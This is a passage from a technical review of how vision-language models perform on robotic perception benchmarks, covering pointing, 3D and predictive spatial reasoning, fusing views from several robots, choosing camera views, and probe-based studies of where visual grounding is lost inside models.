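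IoU exaggerates this weakness, because the same error in pixels lowers the score more on a small target. Shifting a box by 20 pixels gives an IoU of 0.5 on the 60-pixel cup but only 0.2 on a handle 30 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues scored both boxes and points. GPT-5's box score fell from 45.4 on whole objects to 30.3 on parts, while its point score fell only from 68.3 to 64.7. GPT-5 scored 66.1 on where to act and in which direction, measured in the image plane, and people scored 69.4. The images are simulated tabletops with the target in plain view, so real kitchens may well be harder. Still, a robot that needs only a point to aim at will probably do better than the EPIC-Bench figures suggest.

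Shan and colleagues found that models counted nearly as well as people when exactly one object fitted the description, but much worse when none or several did. They attribute the difference to training data in which almost every description has a single match. This matters when robot A looks for the cup behind the cereal box and the right answer is that none is visible. *Point-It-Out* cannot detect this error because its prompts tell models that the object always exists.

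Both models and people score low on 3D positions. In Embodied3DBench, people's average score for finding objects and parts drops from 85.3 in the image plane to 46.6 in 3D, while GPT-5's drops from 53.7 to 31.7. Much of the difficulty lies in judging depth from a picture, which care cannot fully overcome.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the leaders at boxes and points in *Point-It-Out*, yet it scored 20.5 on the same kind of task in Embodied3DBench, lower than its 3D score of 30.7. The low score looks more like a fault in the test than in the model. One possible cause is a mismatch of units, because Gemini models normally give coordinates in thousandths of the image, with the vertical one first, and some other models use pixels. If the scoring assumes pixels, an answer in thousandths will be marked wrong even when the model has found the object. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by writing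 their answer options in each model's own convention.

Training on the same kind of question as the test can raise scores sharply. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 1.3 million generated questions, and its 3D average rose from 40.1 to 72.5, above the human score of 61.2. The training questions came from the same simulation pipeline as the test, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain would carry over to a real kitchen.

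### Does multiple choice let a model guess?

Shan and colleagues object to multiple-choice tests of perception, as does *Point-It-Out*. The options include the right answer, and a model can use ordinary knowledge to rule out some of the others. A model asked whether the cup is on the table, in the oven, under the rug or on the ceiling can choose well without an image. A result from outside robotics gives this objection some support. Lee and colleagues ran a language model on MMMU-Pro without the pictures, and it still did far better than random guessing.

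Gupta and colleagues defend their multiple-choice format by arguing that boxes and points bring errors of their own, since a box around a pair of scissors includes background and a click there would count as a hit. They wrote wrong options that are close to the right answer, and human reviewers removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy. Only about 22% of the candidate questions remained, which is one reason for the low scores. Their check against guessing is less convincing. They found that always choosing the same letter scores 22% to 28%, but a model that guesses from the wording does not always choose the same letter. The weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 28.0% overall, the same as always choosing A.

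A better argument for the format is that it seems to rank models much as tests of acting do. Across 12 models, the order on AgentVQA's spatial planning questions closely matched the order on SpatialWorld, a test in which models act in simulators (rank correlation 0.895, where 1 is an identical order). Similar rankings do not show that a model scoring 60% on questions would complete 60% of tasks.

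Embodied3DBench allows a rough comparison of formats because the same models answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether a book is left or right of a toy, and also located objects in the image.

| Model | Choosing the relation (% right) | Pointing at the object (score) | Drawing a box (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.7 | 68.3 | 45.4 |
| InternVL3-38B | 79.1 | 32.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.3 | 82.3 | 49.0 |

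Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the best of the 13 models at pointing and among the worst at relations, so a multiple-choice ranking is a poor basis for choosing a model to point at cups. But the comparison doesn't prove that InternVL3-38B guessed its answers about relations from language patterns. Saying which of two objects is further left takes less precision than locating either one, and the two tasks differ in content as well as format.

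Shan and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison when they asked five models to count the objects matching a description, once while drawing boxes and once without. If the models had been guessing, having to draw boxes might have made them use the image and raised their scores a lot. Four of the five did count better with boxes, but by less than four points, and InternVL3.5 did slightly worse. For counting, at least, the format made little difference. The missing experiment would ask the same question about the same image in both formats and also run the multiple-choice version without the image.

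### Working out what a movement did

*ActionEQA*, by Bao, Wang and colleagues at Northwestern University (2026), tests whether a model can connect what a robot sees with what its arm does. Its 8,795 multiple-choice questions are built from recordings of real robot arms. In three of the six question types, the model is given images from before and after a movement and chooses the action that links them. In the other three, it is given the first image and the action, and chooses the resulting image. The action may be a goal ("Put the lemon on the plate"), a description of the motion (move along the X axis, rotate clockwise around Z) or seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, rotation and opening.

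In March 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 34 models at 58.4%, while people scored 95.6%. The model scored 70.4% on goals, 43.4% on descriptions of motion and 61.5% on raw numbers. Bao and colleagues conclude that the middle level, descriptions of motion, is the bottleneck, especially where it involves rotation.

The recovery on raw numbers may be partly an artefact of the answer options. The wrong answers to these questions were made by flipping signs in the right one, setting its largest movement to zero or moving its values to the wrong axis. The right answer therefore resembles each wrong one more than the wrong ones resemble each other, and a model could spot it without the images. Claude Opus 4's results are consistent with this. On one of the three sets of recordings, it chose the right numbers 71.9% of the time, but when the options were images, it chose the right one only 29.5%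 of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Testing the models on the numbers alone would show whether they can find the right answer without the images.

Bao and colleagues also sorted 150 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors by cause. Perceptual errors, in which the model missed or invented something in the image, made up 59% of errors on goals, 51% on descriptions of motion and 44% on raw numbers. Errors about space and time rose from 19% to 24% to 32% across the same three levels, and common-sense mistakes made up the rest. This pattern is plausible because recognising a lemon is mostly perception, while working out a rotation of 5.66 degrees also takes geometry. But with only about 50 errors per level, chance alone would produce a gap like that between 59% and 44% in about one sample in eight.

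### Predicting a scene that nobody has photographed

*SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), from Zhejiang University, tests whether models can predict the result of a change to a scene, such as whether a cup will be visible after an agent moves a cereal box. Its 3,862 questions cover 182 real indoor scenes. The model sees the original room, reads that something has been moved, turned or removed, and answers a question about the result without seeing it.

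According to Leiphone's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大*, a Chinese news article from November 2026, the best of 21 models got 58.0% right on predictive spatial reasoning, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for guessing. The gap was similar on *CausalSpatial*, a test of what-if questions about collisions, fit, hidden objects and paths, where GPT-5 scored 54% and people scored 84%.

The stronger models in *SpaceCast-Bench* did better when the whole room turned than when one object moved. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69.4% when the room turned and 45.3% when one object moved. Turning everything together doesn't change the relations between objects from any one object's point of view, so some of those questions may need very little prediction.

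When the prompt described each object's position, size and orientation in words, the scores of closed models such as GPT and Gemini rose by 30.7 points on average, and those of general-purpose open models by 10.9. A large part of the closed models' difficulty was therefore working out the 3D layout from the photographs, and they could handle the change fairly well once they had the layout. Having an image generator draw the changed room first helped less, because the generated picture was often wrong.

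Six models trained specifically on spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, close to guessing. Their training seems to have taught them to answer particular kinds of questions about a fixed scene, and this skill did not extend to a scene that changes.

### What a stored picture leaves out

In all these tests, somebody has already decided where to look. Zhang and colleagues discarded frames in which the target covered 3,000 pixels or fewer, about 55 by 55, or in which other things hid 30% of it or more. They would have discarded A's view of the hidden cup. Some EPIC-Bench items highlight the relevant object, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on those tasks from 34.0 to 45.4. A robot gets no highlighting, and if its view is blocked or blurred, it has to detect this and move its camera.

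These tests also require little memory. The model receives the question and all the images together, so it never has to recall where a cup was twenty images earlier, or decide on seeing the cup whether to remember its position.

Noticing a change is harder to test with stored pictures, because the question tends to reveal that something changed. Bao and colleagues show images from before and after a movement side by side and ask which action explains the difference. When B puts the cup in the tub, A gets no such question and has to notice that its list is out of date while reaching for the plate.

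## Tests that combine the views of several robots

Robot B's camera shows the cup going into the tub, so robot A could correct its list if the robots pooled what they see. Researchers use the term "fusion" for combining evidence from several views into one account of the scene.

Go back to the table before anybody clears it. A sees the cereal box, the plate and the bowl. B sees those three and the cup. To merge the two lists, a model has to match objects across the views, so that A's plate and B's plate become one entry. It has to align direction and scale. The plate is on A's left and B's right, and a cup that covers 32 pixels from 1.5 m covers only 16 from 3 m. It also has to count each object once:

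objects on the table = seen by A + seen by B − seen by both = 3 + 4 − 3 = 4

If the model misses one match, its total is five. Finally, the model has to settle conflicts, such as when A reports no cup and B reports one. Separate software can do this with written rules, as Nguyen and colleagues' program did for stacked blocks. But most tests of fusion give all the images to one VLM and score only its answer.

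### Matching an object across two images

In October 2025, *Seeing Across Views* separately measured matching, the ability to find the same object in two pictures. Its 1,708 multiple-choice questions, with five options each, come from recordings of robot arms with several cameras around them, so the views show one robot's scene rather than coming from a team of robots. On the matching questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 39.5% and GPT-5 got 29.0%, while guessing gives 17.8% and people got 95.0%.

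Longer reasoning seems to help little with matching. GPT-5-chat, a version of GPT-5 that reasons less before answering, scored 4.9% on keeping objects' relative positions consistent in 3D, while the full GPT-5 scored 82.4%. On matching, GPT-5-chat scored 30.0% and GPT-5 scored 29.0%. The models may differ in other ways, but a plausible explanation is that reasoning in words can fix an inconsistent layout but can't recover a match the model never picked up from the pixels.

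The matching questions are also hard to guess from their wording. GPT-4 Turbo scored 19.0% on them without images. But it scored 41.7% on questions about choosing a plan of action, also without images, more than GPT-4o's 33.3% with images. The planning questions are therefore a weaker test of vision.

### Counting, relations and grasp points

*Ego to World* (2026), a benchmark and training method from March 2026, comes closer to a team of robots. One central VLM receives images from several robots' cameras and a question. There are three tasks:

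- Counting, such as how many pizzas are in a kitchen.
- Relations between objects that never appear in the same image.
- Grasp points, where an instruction such as "grasp the thing to the left of the banana" calls for a pixel in one particular robot's image.

The score for a grasp point is 100 × max(0, 1 − d/100), where d is the distance in pixels from the true point. A miss of 20 pixels scores 80, and a miss of 100 pixels or more scores zero.

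| Model | Counting (%) | Relations, simulated (%) | Relations, real (%) | Grasp points, simulated | Grasp points, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 72.5 | 50.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.5 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained on the task | 17.0 | 17.0 | 64.5 | 28.8 | 5.8 |
| The same after worked examples | 44.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 91.0 | 40.8 |
| The same after worked examples and rewards | 61.0 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 95.7 | 44.3 |

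GPT-5 averaged 54.5% on the three reasoning columns and 31.2 on the two grasping columns. The fully trained 7B model averaged 82.7% and 70.0.

The scores in the real-image column for relations are inflated for every model. The prompt for writing those questions specifies a yes/no format, in which guessing would get about half right, and reliance mainly on the first image. The images come from Ego4D, a collection of videos from wearable cameras, and the second image in a pair is a later frame, so each pair shows the views of one moving camera at two moments, not of two robots at the same moment. Without that column, GPT-5 averages 45.5% and the trained model 79.0%.

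Some of the simulated questions may not need two views either. In each of the benchmark's three published examples, one image is enough to answer the question. In the pizza example, the first image shows two pizzas and the second shows the same two plus a third. A model given both images still has to recognise the repeats, or it will count five. GPT-5 answered two because it mistook one pizza for a roast chicken, which is not an error in combining the views.

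### Training with a cross-view reward

The 7B model's training had two stages. It first learned from worked examples, whose reasoning steps software assembled from the simulator's true object positions. Then came reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each question, software gave each answer a reward R, and training made an answer more likely in proportion to its advantage, (R − group average) / group standard deviation. The reward is

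R = 0.1 × format + 0.7 × answer + 0.2 × overlap + 0.1 × boxes

The format part is 1 if the reasoning and the answer appear in the required places. The answer part is 1 for a correct answer, or the distance score for a grasp point. The overlap part is 1 if the model correctly counts the objects that appear in more than one view. The boxes part is the average IoU between the model's boxes and the true ones.

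Suppose the question is how many objects are on the table, and the correct answer is four. A response that correctly reports three shared objects, answers four and draws boxes with an IoU of 0.8 earns 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.08 = 1.08. If the model fails to match the plate between views, reports two shared objects and answers five, it earns 0.18. A response that gets the overlap wrong but answers four by luck earns 0.88, only 0.2 less than the first response.

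*Ego to World* also trained versions of the model with one part of the reward left out. The last row below shows the model trained on the worked examples alone.

| Part left out | Counting (%) | Relations, simulated (%) | Grasp points, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 97.0 | 95.7 |
| Answer | 10.5 | 15.5 | 40.3 |
| Boxes | 50.5 | 90.5 | 74.3 |
| Overlap | 56.5 | 90.0 | 84.3 |
| Format | 58.5 | 93.0 | 89.3 |
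| No reinforcement learning | 44.5 | 88.0 | 91.0 |

Without the answer part of the reward, reinforcement learning undid most of what the model had learned from the worked examples. The overlap part, which is meant to teach matching, had a surprisingly small effect on counting. With 200 test questions per task, the fall from 61.0% to 56.5% is nine questions, which could easily be chance. The fall from 97.0% to 90.0% on relations is less likely to be chance. But all four partial rewards left the model worse at grasp points than it was before reinforcement learning, so some of these differences may reflect unstable training more than the value of a particular part.

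Most of the improvement came from the worked examples, which raised the average reasoning score from 32.8% to 72.3%. The later stage of training with rewards added another ten points. Both stages used the same kinds of scene as the test, but none of the test scenes themselves.

### An overhead camera and a robot trial

*Ego to World* compared the robots' own views with a single overhead image, which covers the whole workspace and so needs no fusion. The 7B model scored 54.0% on relations with the overhead image and 97.0% with the robots' own views. On counting, it scored 34.0% and 61.0%, respectively. The paper attributes the gap to distortion and lost detail in the overhead image. Training may also have contributed, since a model trained on the robots' own views would be at a disadvantage with an overhead image. The paper does not specify whether the overhead version had its own training.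 The result therefore supports close-up views for this model, but it is weak evidence against overhead cameras in general.

For the physical trial, two robot arms and a mobile base each had a depth camera, and the cameras shared one map. The model received only the colour images and the instruction, and returned a pixel. Other software outlined the object at that pixel, measured its position and planned the grasp, and the arm then moved without checking again. The model succeeded in 65% of attempts to pick up the blue block farthest from a strawberry and put it on a red block. For picking up a carambola (star fruit) in line with a banana, the results table gives both 20% and 30%, while the text gives only 30%. RoboPoint, an earlier pointing model, scored zero throughout.

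The most common failure was pointing to the edge of the right object, where depth readings are unreliable. Grasp scores also fell from 95.7 on simulated images to 44.3 on real ones, which suggests that the model's main limit is its precision on real objects.

### A drone and a ground vehicle

A drone and a ground vehicle see a scene more differently than two robots at a table do. *AirGroundBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,021 simulated pairs of images, each pair taken by a drone and a ground vehicle at the same moment. The benchmark has 62,000 four-option questions and 115 navigation tasks. The best model in June 2026, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, averaged 57.1% on the questions, while people averaged 80.9%.

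| Task | Best model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the scene | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 96.9 | 95.6 |
| Direction from the vehicle to the drone | Qwen3.5-Plus, 48.3 | 91.7 |
| Matching an object across the views | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, 56.8 | 74.4 |
| Distance between drone and vehicle | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 72.3 | 78.0 |
| Relations from an imagined viewpoint | Qwen3.5-397B, 48.4 | 77.8 |
| Navigation, tasks completed | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, 38.7 | 83.9 |

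The models judge distance almost as well as people do, but they are much worse at judging direction. This is a serious weakness for a team, because a vehicle that misjudges where the drone is will also misplace everything the drone reports.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20.7% on direction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.2%, all below the 25% expected from guessing. Most scores on this task are multiples of 1/29, which suggests that each model answered only 29 such questions. Guessing on 29 questions would give five or fewer correct answers, as Claude apparently got, nearly one time in four, so these scores aren't enough to conclude that the models systematically reverse directions.

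In the navigation tasks, a model receives new images from both robots after each move and chooses the next move. The best model completed 38.7% of tasks and people completed 83.9%, although the paper's text gives the human figure as about 90%. Neither 38.7% nor 83.9% can come from 115 tasks, but they match 12 and 26 out of 31, so the tested set was probably smaller than 115. Even with 31 tasks, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

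### Could one view have been enough?

Li and colleagues tested five models on *AirGroundBench* with each view alone, and the models scored between 35% and 45%. They should have scored about 25% if every question needed both images, so some questions must be answerable from a single image, or from the wording and the options. *AirGroundBench* does not report a text-only baseline, which would separate these two explanations.

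Every model did better with both images, but this does not prove fusion either. A model might answer some questions from the drone's image alone and others from the vehicle's alone. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses with a 25% chance of being right. If no question needs both images, the highest score it can reach with both is

score from the drone's view + score from the vehicle's view − 25

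| Model | Drone only (%) | Vehicle only (%) | Highest score without fusion (%) | Both views (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 38.7 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 40.9 | 37.5 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.3 | 35.4 | 50.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.8 | 38.9 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 44.7 | 35.5 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Only Doubao clearly beats this limit. Two of the Qwen models also beat it, but by margins that could be chance, and Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B could have reached their scores without combining the views. The assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses is crude, since a second image can also make a model sure of an answer it half knew. Still, the table suggests that much of the benefit of a second view comes from having more to look at, and less from combining the views.

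*AirCopBench* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on scenes that several drones observe, including under degraded conditions. Each question shows the same moment from two to six drones, according to a model card on AlphaNeural, a model-hosting site. According to *α³-SecBench* (2026), the benchmark has over 14,600 questions, and the strongest of 40 models performed well below people. One of its four groups of questions, perception assessment, covers the quality of perception itself, which matters when a team has to decide whose image to trust.

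### Putting objects on shared axes

Robots that share a map have to convert what each camera shows into the map's directions. *MultiView-Bench* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) isolates this step with simple rendered scenes. Coloured rods mark the X, Y and Z axes, and for each axis the model has to identify whether one object is in the positive direction from another, in the negative direction, or level with it. This makes 27 possible answers, so random guessing is correct 3.7% of the time.

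In the August 2026 version, which covers 15 models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with 63.3%, when given six views from around the scene. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.3%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 54.3% and GPT-4o 2.0%. With one view, no model reached 34%, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 18.0%. All eight newer models gained from the extra views, by 25.5 points on average. Only five of the seven older models gained, by 12.2 points on average. These results show more real use of several views than the *AirGroundBench* results, as well as rapid progress. GPT-6 Astra was not tested.

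The models usually identified the objects and described their positions in the picture correctly, but then misjudged which way an axis pointed. Many seemed to assume the textbook arrangement of axes instead of reading the rods. When Zhang, Sui and colleagues turned the axes by 180 degrees, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 23.0% to 0.0%, which is worse than guessing and suggests a consistent error. GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed at 180 degrees, going from 83.7% to 82.3%, but fell to 66.0% at 135 degrees. These tests used flat views from the front, side and top, which are easier than the six angled views. If the two robots' map has axes at an odd angle to the table, that alone could lead a model to put the cup on the wrong side of the box.

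### Choosing the next view

A robot also has to decide where to look next, and a team has to decide which robot's camera to use. Zhang, Sui and colleagues built ViewNavigator, a harness in which a language model picks the next camera position, a VLM judges each axis from that position, and software keeps a running estimate of the answer.

For each axis, the software stores counts for positive, level and negative, which all start at 1. The belief in "positive" is its count divided by the total. In the full version, the VLM judges six images taken from almost the same position. If the votes agree, they add to the counts, with a discount because six is a small sample. At the mildest discount, six votes for "positive" raise the belief from 0.33 to 0.53, and six more raise it to 0.61, above the stopping threshold of 0.6. A split of three, two and one adds nothing. Because the images are so similar,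 a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it appears, as with repeated images in the method of Azran and colleagues.

A simpler version used one image per position and no more images than the fixed six-view test. It raised GPT-5's score from 49% to 61%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 5% to 25% and GPT-4o's from 2% to 19%. Choosing where to look therefore helped even without extra images, although the harness used more computation. The full version, which could visit ten positions, raised GPT-5's score by 27 points, but weaker models scored lower with it than with six views.

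The best view also depends on the job. A robot needs to look from above to see whether the soup bowl is empty, but it needs the view from the north side to grasp the cup. In *Seeing What Execution Needs* (November 2026), Jian and Xu tested this at a simulated coffee station. A model was given 12 pictures of the station and a command, such as grinding coffee or placing a cup, and chose three of the pictures. A program then attempted the command with the evidence in those views. The program was the same for every model, so differences in success came from the choice of views.

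Seven models succeeded in 26.0% to 42.9% of cases, with Sonar Pro lowest and Grok 4.3 highest. The group included no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Several models were nearly perfect at commands that depend on large, obvious parts, such as placing a cup under the spout, but did badly when the important part was small or half hidden, such as the chute that carries ground coffee.

Jian and Xu also built a rule-based selector, which reached about 99% success. For each picture, it counts the facts that the command still requires and the picture should reveal, then subtracts a penalty for taking the picture. The gap between 99% and 42.9% is not a fair measure of the models' weakness, because the selector works from a list of the parts that each camera covers and a hand-written list of the facts that each command needs. When a small trained image classifier replaced the list of parts, success stayed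 at about 99%, so the pictures contain the necessary information. The selector still needed the hand-written list of facts. A version that ignored the command succeeded almost every time at serving but never at the other four tasks.

Looking in the right place helps only if the agent then updates its beliefs. *Theory of Space* (2026), a study of models that explore an environment, found that the models explored very redundantly and failed to overwrite outdated beliefs, especially when they worked from images. In a team, such a model might receive B's new picture of the empty table and still keep the cup on its list.

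### Images that arrive together

Fusing views is easier in these tests than it would be for a working team of robots. Apart from the later video frames in *Ego to World*, the images show one moment or a scene where nothing moves, and every image reaches the model intact. *Ego to World* lists synchronised snapshots and the lack of moving objects among its limitations. If B pushes a cup across the table at 20 cm per second and its image is half a second older than A's, the two images show the cup in positions 10 cm apart. That could cause the same mix-up between identical cups as B's heading error.

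Some recordings have more realistic faults. *CoPeD-Advancing Multi-Robot Collaborative Perception* (2024) contains noisy data from real ground robots and drones whose sensors record at different rates. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of drone research, describes V2U4Real as a similar source of imperfect air-ground data. Questions about such recordings could test whether a VLM detects that two images were taken at different times.

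If B's image never reaches A, the right response may be to ask for it again, but multiple-choice questions normally don't include that option. Robots that communicate while acting may also send words instead of images. If B reports "cup on the left", A has no image to check whose left B means.

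## Evidence from inside the models on where grounding is lost

Suppose robot B has a clear view of the cup, but its VLM leaves the cup off its list. Several faults could produce this omission. The image encoder may not have recorded the cup, or the language model may have failed to use what the encoder recorded. The model may also have attended to another part of the image, attached the cup's features to the bowl, or relied more on patterns learned from text than on the image. Each fault needs a different fix, and researchers try to tell them apart by examining the vectors inside open-weight models.

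Their main tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from those vectors. If h is the vector for the soup bowl, a linear probe computes a score w·h + b for "full" and another for "empty" and picks the higher. Training the probe does not change the VLM. If the probe reads "full" from the encoder's output and the VLM answers "empty", the encoder recorded the soup and the error arose later in the model. A probe can also succeed for a bad reason, such as learning that bowls usually hold soup, so researchers test it on objects outside its training set.

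### What the encoder records

Early work attributed the loss of grounding to the encoder. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) traces this view to papers such as *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which proposed combining several encoders to offset the weaknesses of one.

Experiments that change the encoder but keep the rest of the design give this view some support. Wang and colleagues tested VLMs with different encoders on about 10,000 items, each with an image, a true caption and a false one, and counted an error when the model rated the false caption as more probable. The VLM made fewer errors about which objects were present with CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, but did better on colours and actions with DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) also found that a different type of encoder improved localisation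 under the same training recipe.

But swapping the encoder changes both what visual information is recorded and how well the language model can use it. When Fu and colleagues read answers directly from the encoders, DINOv2 was the best on five of six tasks, yet it never produced the best VLM. Wang and colleagues found that adding or joining several encoders' features often gave worse results than using one encoder, which is hard to explain if the main problem is detail the encoders miss.

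Probes suggest that the encoder preserves a lot of detail. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tests whether models can transcribe a grid cell by cell. On a 12 by 12 grid, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35% of the cells right, where guessing gives 33%. A probe on its encoder got every cell right on a 32 by 32 grid. The probe used vectors from before the step that merges neighbouring patches, so the merging may have lost some of the detail.

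Some information does seem to be missing from the start. *SpatialProbe* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) probed 18 open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on simulated tabletop scenes. The questions covered where an object was, which way it faced, and whether two block shapes would fit together. In the table, 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means perfect.

| Property | Read by probes | Models' own answers |
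|---|---|---|
| Position | 84 to 94 at every stage | 51 |
| Orientation | 49 to 58 at every stage | 15 |
| Whether two shapes fit | 19 to 20 in the image tokens, 4 to 5 later in the model | 0 |

Even in the image tokens, the probes could barely detect whether two shapes fit, and a nonlinear probe did no better. The signal they found mostly reflected whether a block was rotated, not its shape. A robot is better off measuring both the plate and the tub to judge whether one will fit in the other.

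### Recorded but unused

For position and orientation, the models contained much more information than their answers used. Fu and colleagues found a similar gap in older models in 2025. In one of their tasks, the model is given a marked point in one photograph and has to choose the matching point from four in a second photograph. Comparing DINOv2's vectors for the points gave the right choice 81.9% of the time. A VLM built on the same encoder was right 17.0% of the time, and 25.1% of the time when given a blank image. This is somewhat unfair to the VLM, because it has to find the marks and their letters first, while the vector comparison is given the exact location of every point.

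Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, used a stricter test, a probe on the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B differed by task:

- When one of four shapes in the second image was an exact copy of the marked shape, the model got 41% and the probe 64%. The result of the comparison had reached the answer position, but the output did not use it.
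- When the task was to match parts of different objects of the same kind, such as the fronts of two cars, the model got 44% and the probe 43%. A readout from the image tokens did 16 points better than the probe, so the information was lost on the way.
- When the two pictures showed the same scene, the model got 77% and the probe 80%.

The last task most resembles two robots matching a plate between their views, and it shows little hidden information. However, its two views differ much less than those of robots on opposite sides of a table.

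Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how many errors come from unused information. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. To test whether a model had recorded that a traffic light was red, for example, they converted the vectors for that part of the image into a ranking of words and checked whether "red" ranked above other colours. A classifier that combined the rankings from all layers found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

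Because the classifier makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and measured how often the classifier then found no evidence:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (the same share after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the classifier flags 15.6% of the errors as lacking the evidence. The published bound of 77.5% implies that it recognises missing evidence about 69% of the time, so at most 15.6 / 0.69 ≈ 23% of the errors can really lack it. These figures cover colour, material and shape, and the share for positions may be quite different.

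A gap between a probe and a model can also look larger than it is, because the probe gets training on the task and the model usually doesn't. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), models had to count the blocks of each colour in an object shown from two opposite sides. People got 93.3% right, while the best of 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 7.2%. Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.0%, but a probe on the input to its language model scored 65.0%. After training on 800 examples, the model itself scored 68.6%, about the same as the probe.

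Even then, the trained model did not use its counts consistently. It correctly identified the most common colours 35.0% of the time from the images and 74.2% of the time when the prompt included its own counts as text. This supports using pipelines that describe the scene in text before planning.

### Attention to the wrong region

Inside a language model, each token gathers information from earlier tokens through attention, a set of weights that add up to 1. In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured these weights in LLaVA-1.5 on questions such as where a beer bottle is in relation to an armchair. Image tokens made up about 90% of the input but got about 10% of the attention. Raising the attention on the whole image did not help. Answers were more often right when the attention fell on the two objects in question. In one middle layer, attention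 overlapped more with the objects for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no connection.

Chen and colleagues then changed how concentrated the model's attention was by multiplying the raw attention scores by a number α before the model converted them to weights. Three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0 normally get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. With α = 2, the weights become 87%, 12% and 2%, and with α = 0.5 they become 51%, 31% and 19%. The method concentrates attention when the model is confident in its answer and spreads it out when it isn't. This raised LLaVA-1.6's score from 48.2% to 98.2% on one set of staged pictures with two objects, but only from 59.7% to 63.1% on a set of ordinary photographs, which are more like real kitchens.

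Other results suggest that misplaced attention does not explain every failure. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that the deeper layers of several model families often attended to the right region even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting that region raised accuracy without any training. Veikherman and colleagues raised the attention on the correct object, which fixed 25.2% of the errors where their classifier had found evidence and 12% of the rest. Most of the errors therefore remained even with more attention on the correct object.

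The image region a model needs may not always be the object itself. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, used causal tracing, which damages a model's input and then restores pieces of it to find which ones bring the answer back. The most important image tokens often lay outside the target object. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* found information about object layout spread across background tokens, and strengthening it over the whole image improved answers about spatial relations. If this is right, hiding everything except a cup may help a model identify the cup but make it harder to say where the cup is.

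Studies also disagree about where the layout information comes from. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* identifies the encoder as the main source. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on every layer to read each token's place in the image and found that this information was mostly gone by the end of the encoder. It then reappeared inside the language model, peaking around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. Both papers could be correct, because the first measured the arrangement of objects and the second measured each token's place in the grid.

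### Features attached to the wrong object

A model may record a blue plate and a white cup but report a white plate and a blue cup. Attaching each feature to the right object is called binding. Researchers test it with pictures in which several objects share features.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) follows up a 2024 paper by Campbell and colleagues on binding errors in VLMs. It tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual search, where the model must find one object among others. The model's attention went mainly to wrong objects that shared a feature with the target. The paper proposes that the model represents an object as a combination of separate features, so a red square's vector partly overlaps with a red circle's and interferes with the search.

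*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* found that this kind of overlap, measured between the vectors that represent individual concepts, also correlated strongly with specific kinds of error in Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models. Adding such a vector to a model's internal state could make it report a red flower as blue. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that VLMs use an internal index based on an object's location to keep its features together, and that binding errors occur when this indexing fails.

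*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cites evidence that errors increase when objects are crowded or share features, and that splitting a grid of objects into separate images significantly reduces these errors. B could therefore send the VLM a separate crop of each dish when it needs to know which one is dirty, and use the full image for questions about where things are.

### Language habits that override the image

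Language models learn from text to expect yellow bananas and cups on kitchen tables. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested ten models on images that contradict such expectations, including a blue banana. When a model wrongly answered "yellow", its internal vectors represented "blue" about as strongly as when it answered correctly (the ratio was between 0.81 and 1.20 for every model). Grounding was lost at the end, when the model chose the expected word over the one the image supported.

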